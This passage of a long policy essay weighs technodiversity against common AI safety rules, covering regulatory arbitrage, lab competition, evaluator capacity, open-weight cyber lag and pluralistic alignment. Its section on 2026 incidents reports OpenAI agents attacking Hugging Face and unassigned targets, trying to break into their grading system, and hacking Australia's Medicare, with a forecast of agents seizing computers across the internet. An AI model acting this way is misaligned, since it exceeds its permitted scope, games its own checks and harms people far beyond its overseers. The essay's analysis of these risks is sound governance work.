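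A laboratory can reason this way only if it knows what the others found. A rival that hasn't published may have judged the model dangerous, or may never have considered publishing. Developers who share test results can remove much of the curse while still building different systems.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people hold back from acting alone. The most obvious objection is that dissenters are often right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, points out that even Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. This objection is serious for technodiversity, since a new path usually begins with somebody doing what most others think unwise. The case for conformity is much stronger for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Few national AI projects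 require such a step. A country that trains an unusual model, for example, can stop using it if it turns out badly.

### Choosing the weakest rule

The same logic applies to regulatory arbitrage between governments. Suppose five countries each review new models, and each regulator mistakenly approves a dangerous one 5% of the time. If the regulators' mistakes are independent and a developer needs only one approval, a dangerous model gets through 22.6% of the time. If the developer needs all five approvals, the chance is about one in three million.

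A variety of rules therefore weakens oversight when developers can choose their regulator, and strengthens it when they have to satisfy every regulator. But requiring every regulator's approval also blocks more safe models. If five regulators each independently block 5% of safe models by mistake, together they will block 22.6% of them. This would be hardest on small developers, because they have fewer lawyers to argue with five governments.

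Whether a developer can choose which country's rules to follow depends on what triggers them. A company can avoid a law on models trained within a country by training abroad, but this doesn't work if the law applies to models sold there. A large market can also lead developers to follow stricter rules, as the EU's did with Apertus.

Open-weight models weaken a country's influence over foreign developers. Anyone in Zurich can download a model published under another country's laws, even if its developer never sells anything in Switzerland. Swiss authorities could still punish misuse, but they could not inspect a developer outside their jurisdiction.

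The argument that developers of frontier AI, the most capable systems, may engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving to places with weaker rules rests more on incentives than on examples of companies that have moved. Existing safety laws give companies little reason to move, because complying costs much less than relocating. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act mostly require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

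A company can also meet a weak rule without changing much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that the American company Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He expects companies to write one document for the law and another "for real" if they need to. An inspector who read only the legal document would learn little about how the company makes decisions.

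Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants any American federal AI law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This would stop the most lenient state from becoming a refuge for developers and still let other states experiment with stricter rules, but it would do nothing about developers in other countries.

### When rivals set the pace

The unilateralist's curse depends on somebody making a mistake, whereas competition can lead people to take a risk they recognise. Critch and Krueger (2020) separate the two problems in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listing uncoordinated development among the ways people could come to deploy a dangerous system, and unsafe development races among the social conditions that make the world more hazardous.

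Anthropic's safety policy offers a test of how strong this pressure is. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the policy's first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

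Besides competition, another reason was that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end.

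The company adds that governments had moved slowly and that some protections are beyond what any one firm can provide. The research organisation RAND has defined a level of security meant to stop the world's most capable hackers from stealing a model's weights, and judges it "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face these difficulties too, but would have more time to solve them. The timing also raised suspicion of a link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which put a $200 million contract at risk. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a source who denied any connection.

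Competition has also helped safety practices spread. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added filters to block help with biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that those companies soon became more interested in the practice.

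This is a fair argument for having several developers, since a monopolist has no rival to copy or lose recruits to. But it applies only to practices that recruits or customers can see and care about. Amodei also concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field by being ahead. Thezvi objects that Anthropic's rivals then race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are inadequate.

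By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that developers needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for three steps: first, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees; second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed; and third, governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone; the second requires its competitors to agree.

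Two months later Anthropic did slow down on its own, postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It was also testing a 14-day wait before researchers could use a new leading model to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

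Competition makes restraint harder, but not impossible. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Google had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model since mid-October. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released two new models earlier that November. By the end of the month, according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

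Competition law is meant to stop rivals from colluding, and an agreement between companies to slow down by delaying products could look like collusion. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, treat this as a risk that companies need to manage. The law protects a variety of suppliers, which is usually good for customers, but it also makes it harder for companies to agree on a voluntary common standard.

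The writer Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier, so closing the smaller developers would not affect the main race between them. These companies race because they want the same customers and measure themselves on the same tests. The Swiss universities that built Apertus can delay a release by six weeks without losing a market to OpenAI. Technodiversity in Hui's sense, with developers who have different purposes, might therefore ease competitive pressure, while adding a third company with the same aims as the first two would probably increase it.

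### Many systems, few evaluators

Each new system needs testing, and Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, explains why this was easier when every powerful model needed an enormous data centre. Data centres are hard to hide, and few organisations could afford one, which left regulators with few to watch. Regulators could also use the amount of computation as a rough guide to a model's abilities, and decide before training had finished which models to examine.

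Kembery expected this to change as models became smaller, cheaper and easier to copy. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If that rate held, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 five years later. Regulators would then have to watch thousands of organisations, and a rule based on the amount of computation would miss most of them. Since his 2024 dissertation, the leading models have remained very expensive, but less advanced models have become much easier to obtain.

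In July 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published preliminary results on 23 July.

For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They had to estimate its overall skill at cyberattacks from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

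The computing for a test can be cheap. In The Last Ones, one of the institutes' main tests, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. An attempt costs about $85 with one of Anthropic's Opus models and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Experts had to build the network first, but they can reuse it for every model that works in roughly the same way.

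Today's AI systems are easier to oversee because they are similar. Tests built for American language models also work on Chinese ones, but might be of no use for a system with a new architecture. This is the strongest practical argument against technodiversity. A government could shift the cost of new tests from regulators to developers by asking anyone who wants to deploy a powerful, unusual system to pay for them, though this would favour rich developers.

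Evaluators fall behind even when systems are similar. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave results for a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, with their protections against cyber misuse switched off, broke into it in every completed run. AISI said it expected to test other companies' leading models later but didn't explain the wait, so the cause may not be a shortage of staff. At that point, AISI had published no answer on whether Google's newest model could do the same.

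Several evaluators can divide the work, as the British and American institutes did. They can also check one another, since if two of them run the same test and get different results, they can tell that something is wrong. Countries that develop different AI systems could add evaluators who know other methods and languages and might notice dangers that the existing ones overlook. The number of evaluators could then rise with the number of systems, provided each new developer's country pays for some.

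### How long one developer's caution lasts

A careful company can refuse to release a dangerous model, but it can't stop another from building one. How much its caution helps depends partly on how far behind the others are. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI measured this gap for open-weight models and cyberattacks.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and let them try each one five times. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse, falling below a model that was seven months older and had not led the field. Overall, AISI estimated that these open-weight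 models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

If a company restricted a model with new hacking skills in January, people might be able to download one with similar skills between May and August. They could also remove its safeguards. The open-weight models AISI tested rarely refused requests. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, and the testers asked again.

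Other measurements are less uniform. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved attacking Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Barry later estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew.

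The company Vals found a smaller difference in two simulated networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make several times as many attempts with the weaker model.

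All of these tests are about cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other dangers. Its simulated networks also had no defenders to notice an intruder. The lag could grow, because the best closed models improved sharply in 2026.

When a single failure is enough to cause a harm, the risk depends most on the least careful developer capable of causing it. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic delay the risk but do not remove it. Defenders can use that time, and the same models, to find and repair software flaws. A similar lag in biology would be more worrying, because people have fewer ways to protect themselves against a new pathogen within a few months.

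Open weights have safety benefits too. Outside researchers can look inside the model instead of relying on its developer's account, and some of AISI's own research requires such access. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, and no company can change or withdraw it. These benefits are greatest for models that couldn't do much damage even without protections. They don't require every developer to publish every model, so a limit that applied only to models above a certain level of danger would preserve most of the benefits.

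These open-weight models are also weak examples of technodiversity. They come from different companies, and often from a different country, but AISI could run them through the same tests as American models because they do much the same things. The danger comes from how many developers can build models with a given ability and whether they publish the weights. A truly different system that couldn't help with an attack would not add to that danger.

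### Who checks the overseer

Putting one strong authority in charge may not solve the oversight problems that having many developers can create. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules to keep others out.

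Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere, but a rule that keeps competitors in their current positions benefits whoever is ahead. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies" that would exclude China from governing AI.

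These objections show why the people who write a rule should not be the only ones who can judge whether a system meets it. They don't show that a particular limit is wrong. A ban on helping beginners make nerve agents, for example, would be useful even if a company had a selfish reason to support it. Kembery adds that excessive regulation can let some groups impose their values on others, which advocates of technodiversity also fear.

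Several independent overseers offer some protection, as long as a developer can't pick the most lenient, because one may notice what another missed or was paid to ignore. But overseers who depend on the same company for money or access can all be compromised at once. In the September essay, Amodei proposes that evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, work inside each leading company and report what goes wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same promise to give evaluators access. Thezvi thinks both have done useful things since, but that neither has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

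### What went wrong in 2026

The best-known incident of the year began inside a single company, OpenAI. A group of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Amodei's September essay, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

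Amodei reports that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take control of computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company sells competing systems, and his forecast may be wrong. But such a takeover would be a clear example of how one developer's failure can harm people wherever they live.

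AI systems have already caused harm across borders. SBS News reported in September 2026 that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Even the world's strictest rules for Australian developers would not have applied to an agent trained by an American company.

The agents in these incidents came from one of the two companies that lead the field, so a large variety of developers was not the cause. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the same pool of researchers, compete for the same customers and train their models in similar ways. Shared methods are therefore a more natural explanation for their similar accidents than excessive variety. This makes the incidents closer to the correlated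 failures that worry supporters of technodiversity.

Other explanations are possible. Leading companies have the most capable agents and run the most demanding tests, so they would have the first serious accidents even if their methods differed. They also face pressure to disclose those accidents. A small developer whose agent broke into somebody's network might not notice or might keep quiet, so nobody would count the case.

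Still, having only a few developers at the frontier was not enough to prevent the incidents. A second, quite different system would not have helped Hugging Face either, because it could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking, though better containment at OpenAI might have. Outside investigators did help afterwards, since Amodei relies on METR's investigation to describe how the agents behaved. A common rule on containing agents during tests would have addressed the danger at its source, whatever kind of model the company was testing.

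## Whether different societies mean the same thing by AI safety

A common rule on containing AI agents requires some agreement about what the agents might do wrong, and differences in vocabulary make that agreement harder. In English, "safety" mostly means protection from accidents, while "security" mostly means protection from enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, as do *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish and *usalama* in Swahili. So Swiss, Chilean and Kenyan officials could all translate "AI safety" correctly and still have different dangers in mind.

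### What governments list as dangers

Official documents show more clearly what each government fears, though some are binding laws and others only strategies. China issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023, and a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The EU has the AI Act of 2024 and an accompanying code of practice. In 2025, the Trump administration set out its priorities in America's AI Action Plan, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images. India published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy and a policy on children's safety online in 2024.

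| Risk | China | EU | United States | India | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | The same weapons; cyberattacks | The same weapons; cyberattacks | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | AI in armed conflict, in little detail |
| Loss of control | Systems that copy themselves or seize power | People unable to direct or shut down a model | A subject for research | Disruption of public order and safety | Not a main concern |
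| Fundamental rights | Discrimination, privacy | Central, with bans on social scoring and some biometric surveillance | Mainly free speech | Bias, for example in hiring | Bias; gaps by sex, income and region |
| Political content | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image | AI meant to sway votes; unlabelled deepfakes | Ideological bias in models the government buys | Disinformation campaigns | Disinformation |
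| Child protection | Over-reliance on chatbots | Exploitation of a child's age | Intimate images, including AI-made ones | Children as a vulnerable group | Abuse online |
| Cultural harm | Changes to traditional views of work, having children and education | Little beyond general support for cultural diversity | Not a main concern | Models that don't represent Indian cultures | Loss of indigenous knowledge |

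The lists overlap most on catastrophic misuse. India signed the Seoul statement. China did not, but its own framework includes the same danger, so its decision not to sign doesn't show that Beijing dismisses it.

Loss of control appears on several lists with different meanings. The Chinese committee imagined a system that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from humans. The Indian guidelines treat loss of control as a cause of public disorder. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer would address the Chinese committee's worry, but an Indian official would learn little from it about what happens when an automated payment system fails on a market day.

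Political content divides governments most. Under China's 2024 technical requirements for chatbots, testers ask a model at least 500 forbidden questions, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also ask at least 500 legitimate questions, some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. Chinese regulators regard the required refusals as protection against instability, while American officials regard them as censorship. Under the Action Plan, American officials must check Chinese models for the Communist Party's talking points.

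Under the same plan, the government's standards agency must remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks. The administration presents this as a defence of free speech, but a European official worried mainly about discrimination would see it as neglect.

For African governments, neglect can itself be a danger, because a model with no information about their languages or farming can fail people without saying anything forbidden. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 documents from the African Union, the G20 group of large economies, ASEAN in Southeast Asia and APEC around the Pacific. All four have the same ten priorities, including education, gender equality and climate policy, but they use different tools. To reduce bias, for example, APEC tests rules in controlled trials, while the African Union has committed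 to data that reflects African cultural identity.

Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that rules can work together without being identical. That is plausible for bias. But part of the agreement exists because several countries belong to both ASEAN and APEC. The four bodies also agree more about the benefits AI should provide than about what it must never do, and none of their ten shared priorities is catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

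### Agreement without shared values

The philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens who disagree about God and the good life could live under the same principles of justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the principles for reasons found in its own beliefs. He distinguished this from a truce, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. If one state gained an advantage over the others, it would still keep a limit on AI that it believed in, but it might abandon one it had accepted only because it feared retaliation.

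Rawls had in mind the citizens of a democracy, who share courts and a public culture. Rival states share much less. In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement, which he called "incompletely theorised". People settle a particular case and leave out their deeper reasons, as judges do when they agree on who should win a lawsuit but not on a theory of justice.

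Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought this idea to AI policy. They recommend it when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They had in mind two camps of scholars, not states. One camp worried about present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other about far more powerful future systems. Both could support limits on AI that manipulates what people believe, the first because of surveillance today and the second because a future regime might fix its values in place permanently.

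One of their historical examples does involve rival states. In the 1950s and 1960s, American scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

Stix and Maas also explain how these agreements go wrong. If the parties haven't stated their reasons, nobody knows which new case will break the agreement. A quick deal may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. And people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which hides the dispute without settling what anyone must do. Stix and Maas recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certificate that requires named tests. The Seoul statement was only partly concrete, because it named a danger but set no threshold.

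Technodiversity and common safety standards both assume that societies disagree about AI safety, but the case for cross-cultural cooperation is that much of the disagreement may be misunderstanding. In 2017 the Chinese government said it wanted the country to become a primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some translators wrote "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would dominate the AI industries. Foreign commentators have also described China's social credit system as a single score for 1.4 billion people, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. Translating important documents, holding conferences on different continents and running joint research projects could correct such errors and help people work out which few issues need a global rule.

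Critics reply that norms acceptable to every culture will be too general to guide anyone. But a norm that people from several traditions support for their own reasons may last longer than one based on a single philosophy. Real conflicts are a bigger difficulty, because better translation cannot remove them. American and Chinese officials, for example, understand each other's rules on political content reasonably well but still object to them.

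### One ban, reached from three moral positions

Suppose three officials consider a rule that no AI model may give an untrained person more help towards a biological weapon than public sources already do.

One of them judges rules by their consequences. If a chatbot adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, and satisfying some users' curiosity doesn't justify that. Another is a religious jurist, who holds that killing innocent people is forbidden, and so is knowingly giving a murderer the means, however unlikely the murder. The last follows a Confucian view of government, in which rulers owe their people security and order, and a ruler who lets strangers obtain the means to start a plague has failed in that duty.

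All three can sign. Their agreement is something like an overlapping consensus if each believes in the rule for the reason given, and an incompletely theorised agreement if they never mention their reasons. An inspector would enforce the rule the same way in either case.

The reasons start to matter when somebody asks for an exception. Suppose a vaccine researcher wants to know which mutations would help a virus spread. The first official weighs the lives the vaccine might save against the risk of a leak. The jurist asks what the researcher intends, and the Confucian official asks whether a responsible institution has approved the work. All three may say yes. But if an army wanted a biological weapon to deter its enemies, the first official might agree if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, while the jurist would refuse regardless.

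The drafters therefore have to write the exceptions into the rule. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bases its exceptions on purpose, banning biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Almost every country has joined it without agreeing on a moral theory. But the Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, so signing is poor evidence of what Rawls meant by consensus. Such a rule would be harder to apply to chatbots because a model can rarely verify a user's purpose, so somebody would have to check who the user is.

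### Osoba's forecast of lasting differences

Osoba (2020), in *Technocultural Pluralism*, predicted that AI would remain divided along cultural lines. He used "technoculture" to mean a set of technologies together with the culture around them. He thought a single global technoculture was implausible in the near future and expected existing technocultures to clash, mainly through their regulators. He believed an AI "technocultural cold war" had already begun.

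He admits that the forecast is an extrapolation. Culture influences technology and cultures still differ, so technologies will probably keep differing. His precedent is language, since people have traded and travelled for thousands of years without coming to share one.

Osoba argues that AI learns from data, that privacy laws decide which data developers may use, and that attitudes to privacy vary between cultures. Many states also restrict the export of their citizens' data, a policy known as data localisation. It makes foreign spying harder, keeps data among people who share norms and gives local companies practice in handling it. Osoba expected this to make AI systems diverge. He also expected countries with large populations to win concessions, because companies want customers there.

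Osoba's forecast of friction has held up well. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, and governments disagree openly about what a chatbot may say. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares jurisdictions including the EU, the United States, China, the UK, Brazil and South Africa, and still finds several regulatory philosophies. Rules also cross borders, as Osoba expected. He noted that ideas from the EU's data protection law had reached California. Brazil's AI bill later followed the EU too.

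His forecast fits the models less well. Data localisation mainly restricts personal data, but language models learn largely from the same public web pages. DeepSeek's answers also closely resemble OpenAI's.

Even models built for a particular country may not reflect that country. Most of the country-specific models scored below 15% on the cultural awareness test in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), though some of the low scores may be because these models are weak in general. So far, Osoba has been more accurate about governments than about the AI systems they govern.

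OpenAI's commercial approach is to adapt one global model to many places. In *Our approach to localization*, the company writes that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us" and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. This would keep some of the variety Osoba expected, but as a layer on top of a shared system.

### Three ways for one model to be pluralistic

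Researchers who want one model to serve people with different values call their goal pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three forms of it. Suppose someone asks a model whether an elderly parent should live with their children or in a care home, and 70% of people in the country would say with the children.

A model with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given, such as that of a Confucian or a libertarian. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the population does:

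P_M(y | x) ≈ P_H(y | x)

Here P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people who would give that answer. In the example, the model would recommend living with the children 70% of the time.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evidence for one form of pluralistic alignment is not evidence for another. For instance, if a model changes its answer when told that the user is Japanese, this doesn't show that the new answer represents Japanese views.

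Distributional pluralism is the hardest to combine with safety. If one person in 1,000 would explain how to poison a well, a model that matched the population exactly would explain it in about 1,000 of every million requests. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that such a model may repeat harmful opinions, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. Overton pluralism needs the same restriction, and a steerable model needs a list of perspectives it may adopt. All three forms therefore depend on a limit that somebody has to set from outside.

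Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. Developers have since tried to restore more variety. An earlier system for Overton pluralism needed a group of models tuned to different communities and another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several views, which a university could afford more easily.

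### Experiments with local values

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the values of particular countries. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries, and kept the questions about what people ought to do. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 examples.

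The researchers used these examples to train separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against a different study of national cultures, which rates countries from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and another AI model scored the answers. Training reduced the average distance between a model's scores and its country's real profile by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction, and 27.7% for India, the largest. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced the distance by at most 6.3%.

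People noticed the difference too. Some of the study's 176 human evaluators compared the adapted models with the original without knowing which was which. They chose the adapted model's answer as more typical of their country about 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could have been chance. The evaluators were judging what is typical, so the result doesn't show that they wanted a chatbot to talk that way.

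The adapted models also remained much more alike than the countries are. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the five national profiles, or 30% with another training method. The examples contained plenty of information about national differences, so the training seems to have caused much of the loss. A government that paid for such a model could get one that was measurably more Indian or Japanese but still close to other countries' models.

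National averages also hide disagreement within countries. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same answer, they differed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. A model trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than one trained on men's.

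But women also disagreed with one another, as did men, liberals and conservatives. No group's toxicity ratings scored above 0.44 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity about 53% more by training on every rating than by training on the majority's view. Keeping the disagreement made the models safer by this measure, which suggests that pluralism and safety don't always conflict.

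Teaching a model facts about a culture may not be enough to make its answers respectful. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) paired 24,000 questions about cultural knowledge with 24,000 about safe and respectful behaviour, and found that models that scored higher on knowledge of a culture did not score higher on respect for it.

These experiments show that local values can change a model's behaviour, but they provide little evidence on whether fixed limits survive the change. Agarwal and colleagues set no limits of their own. They checked that the adapted models had kept their general knowledge, but a model could pass that check and still be more willing to help with a weapon than before. The worry is realistic because fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's protections. PLURAL's examples, about 25,000 per country, aren't designed to do harm, so they may leave the protections intact.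 Repeating the weapons tests after each national adaptation would show whether the protections had survived.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, begins with fixed limits, called "red-line principles", on human safety and human rights. A localised ChatGPT that followed these principles would come close to the arrangement many pluralists want, except that one American company wrote them.

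### What people say they want from AI

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and the company changed some of it where they did not. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to accept, and a worldwide sample of that size includes only a few people from most countries.

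A much larger survey found more disagreement. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than those of 21 leading models. Both findings could be true, since people may accept a document's general principles and still want different answers.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Most people would therefore initially distrust a global rule that seemed to come from the United States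 or China alone, even if its content was sensible.

### When the minimum itself is in dispute

Gender equality is a hard case because many people reject it when asked. Some respondents to the values survey said men should have more right to a job than women, and the PLURAL team deliberately generated examples defending that view. Adapting the models hardly shifted their answers on gender towards national attitudes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the models' existing safety training limited the shift, and they ask whether a model that did shift would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias.

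*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes to settle this with a fixed floor that every model must meet, while allowing different values above it. The paper accepts that such a floor rules out many preferences people really have. It also rejects negotiating the floor, because parties with unacceptable values might get those values included. This position is consistent, but it gives great power to whoever sets the floor.

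One way to keep a global minimum short is to include only harms that cross borders and leave the rest to national law, where citizens can fight over it. Pandemics and AI-made sexual images of children cross borders, but biased career advice mostly doesn't. A serious drawback is that such a minimum wouldn't help women in a country with unequal laws. The test doesn't settle everything either, because Chinese officials could say that a foreign chatbot's answers about Tibet cross borders too. Political content would still stay out of the minimum, because other governments would never agree to include it.

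Governments can readily agree that protecting children means banning sexual images of them, but they disagree about whether a chatbot may tell a 15-year-old about contraception or homosexuality. One country treats this information as health advice, while another considers it harmful to children. If a common rule said only "protect children", both countries could claim to comply while doing opposite things.

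A sound rule can also be written by the wrong people. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail in other settings because they assume one culture's idea of harm or fairness, and that these frameworks can override local law and custom. Rules may also assume one kind of economy. Turobov and colleagues point out that Southeast Asia has 117 million informal workers, whom rules written for registered companies don't reach.

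Such objections have less force against a ban on help with biological weapons, because a pathogen would harm people in Nairobi as much as people in Zurich. But Kenya could fairly ask who will be exempt. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. If the armies of a few rich states kept unrestricted models while everyone else accepted limits, the arrangement would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states kept their weapons and the other members promised not to build any.

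Kenya would probably still be safer with the ban than without it. A country with no model that could break the rule gives up little by signing, but its signature is valuable to states that have such models because it closes one possible gap in the ban. Kenyan negotiators could ask for a vote on the threshold, a say in who gets exemptions, and a share of any vaccines or defences that the exempt laboratories produce.

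## How one safety standard can apply to different designs

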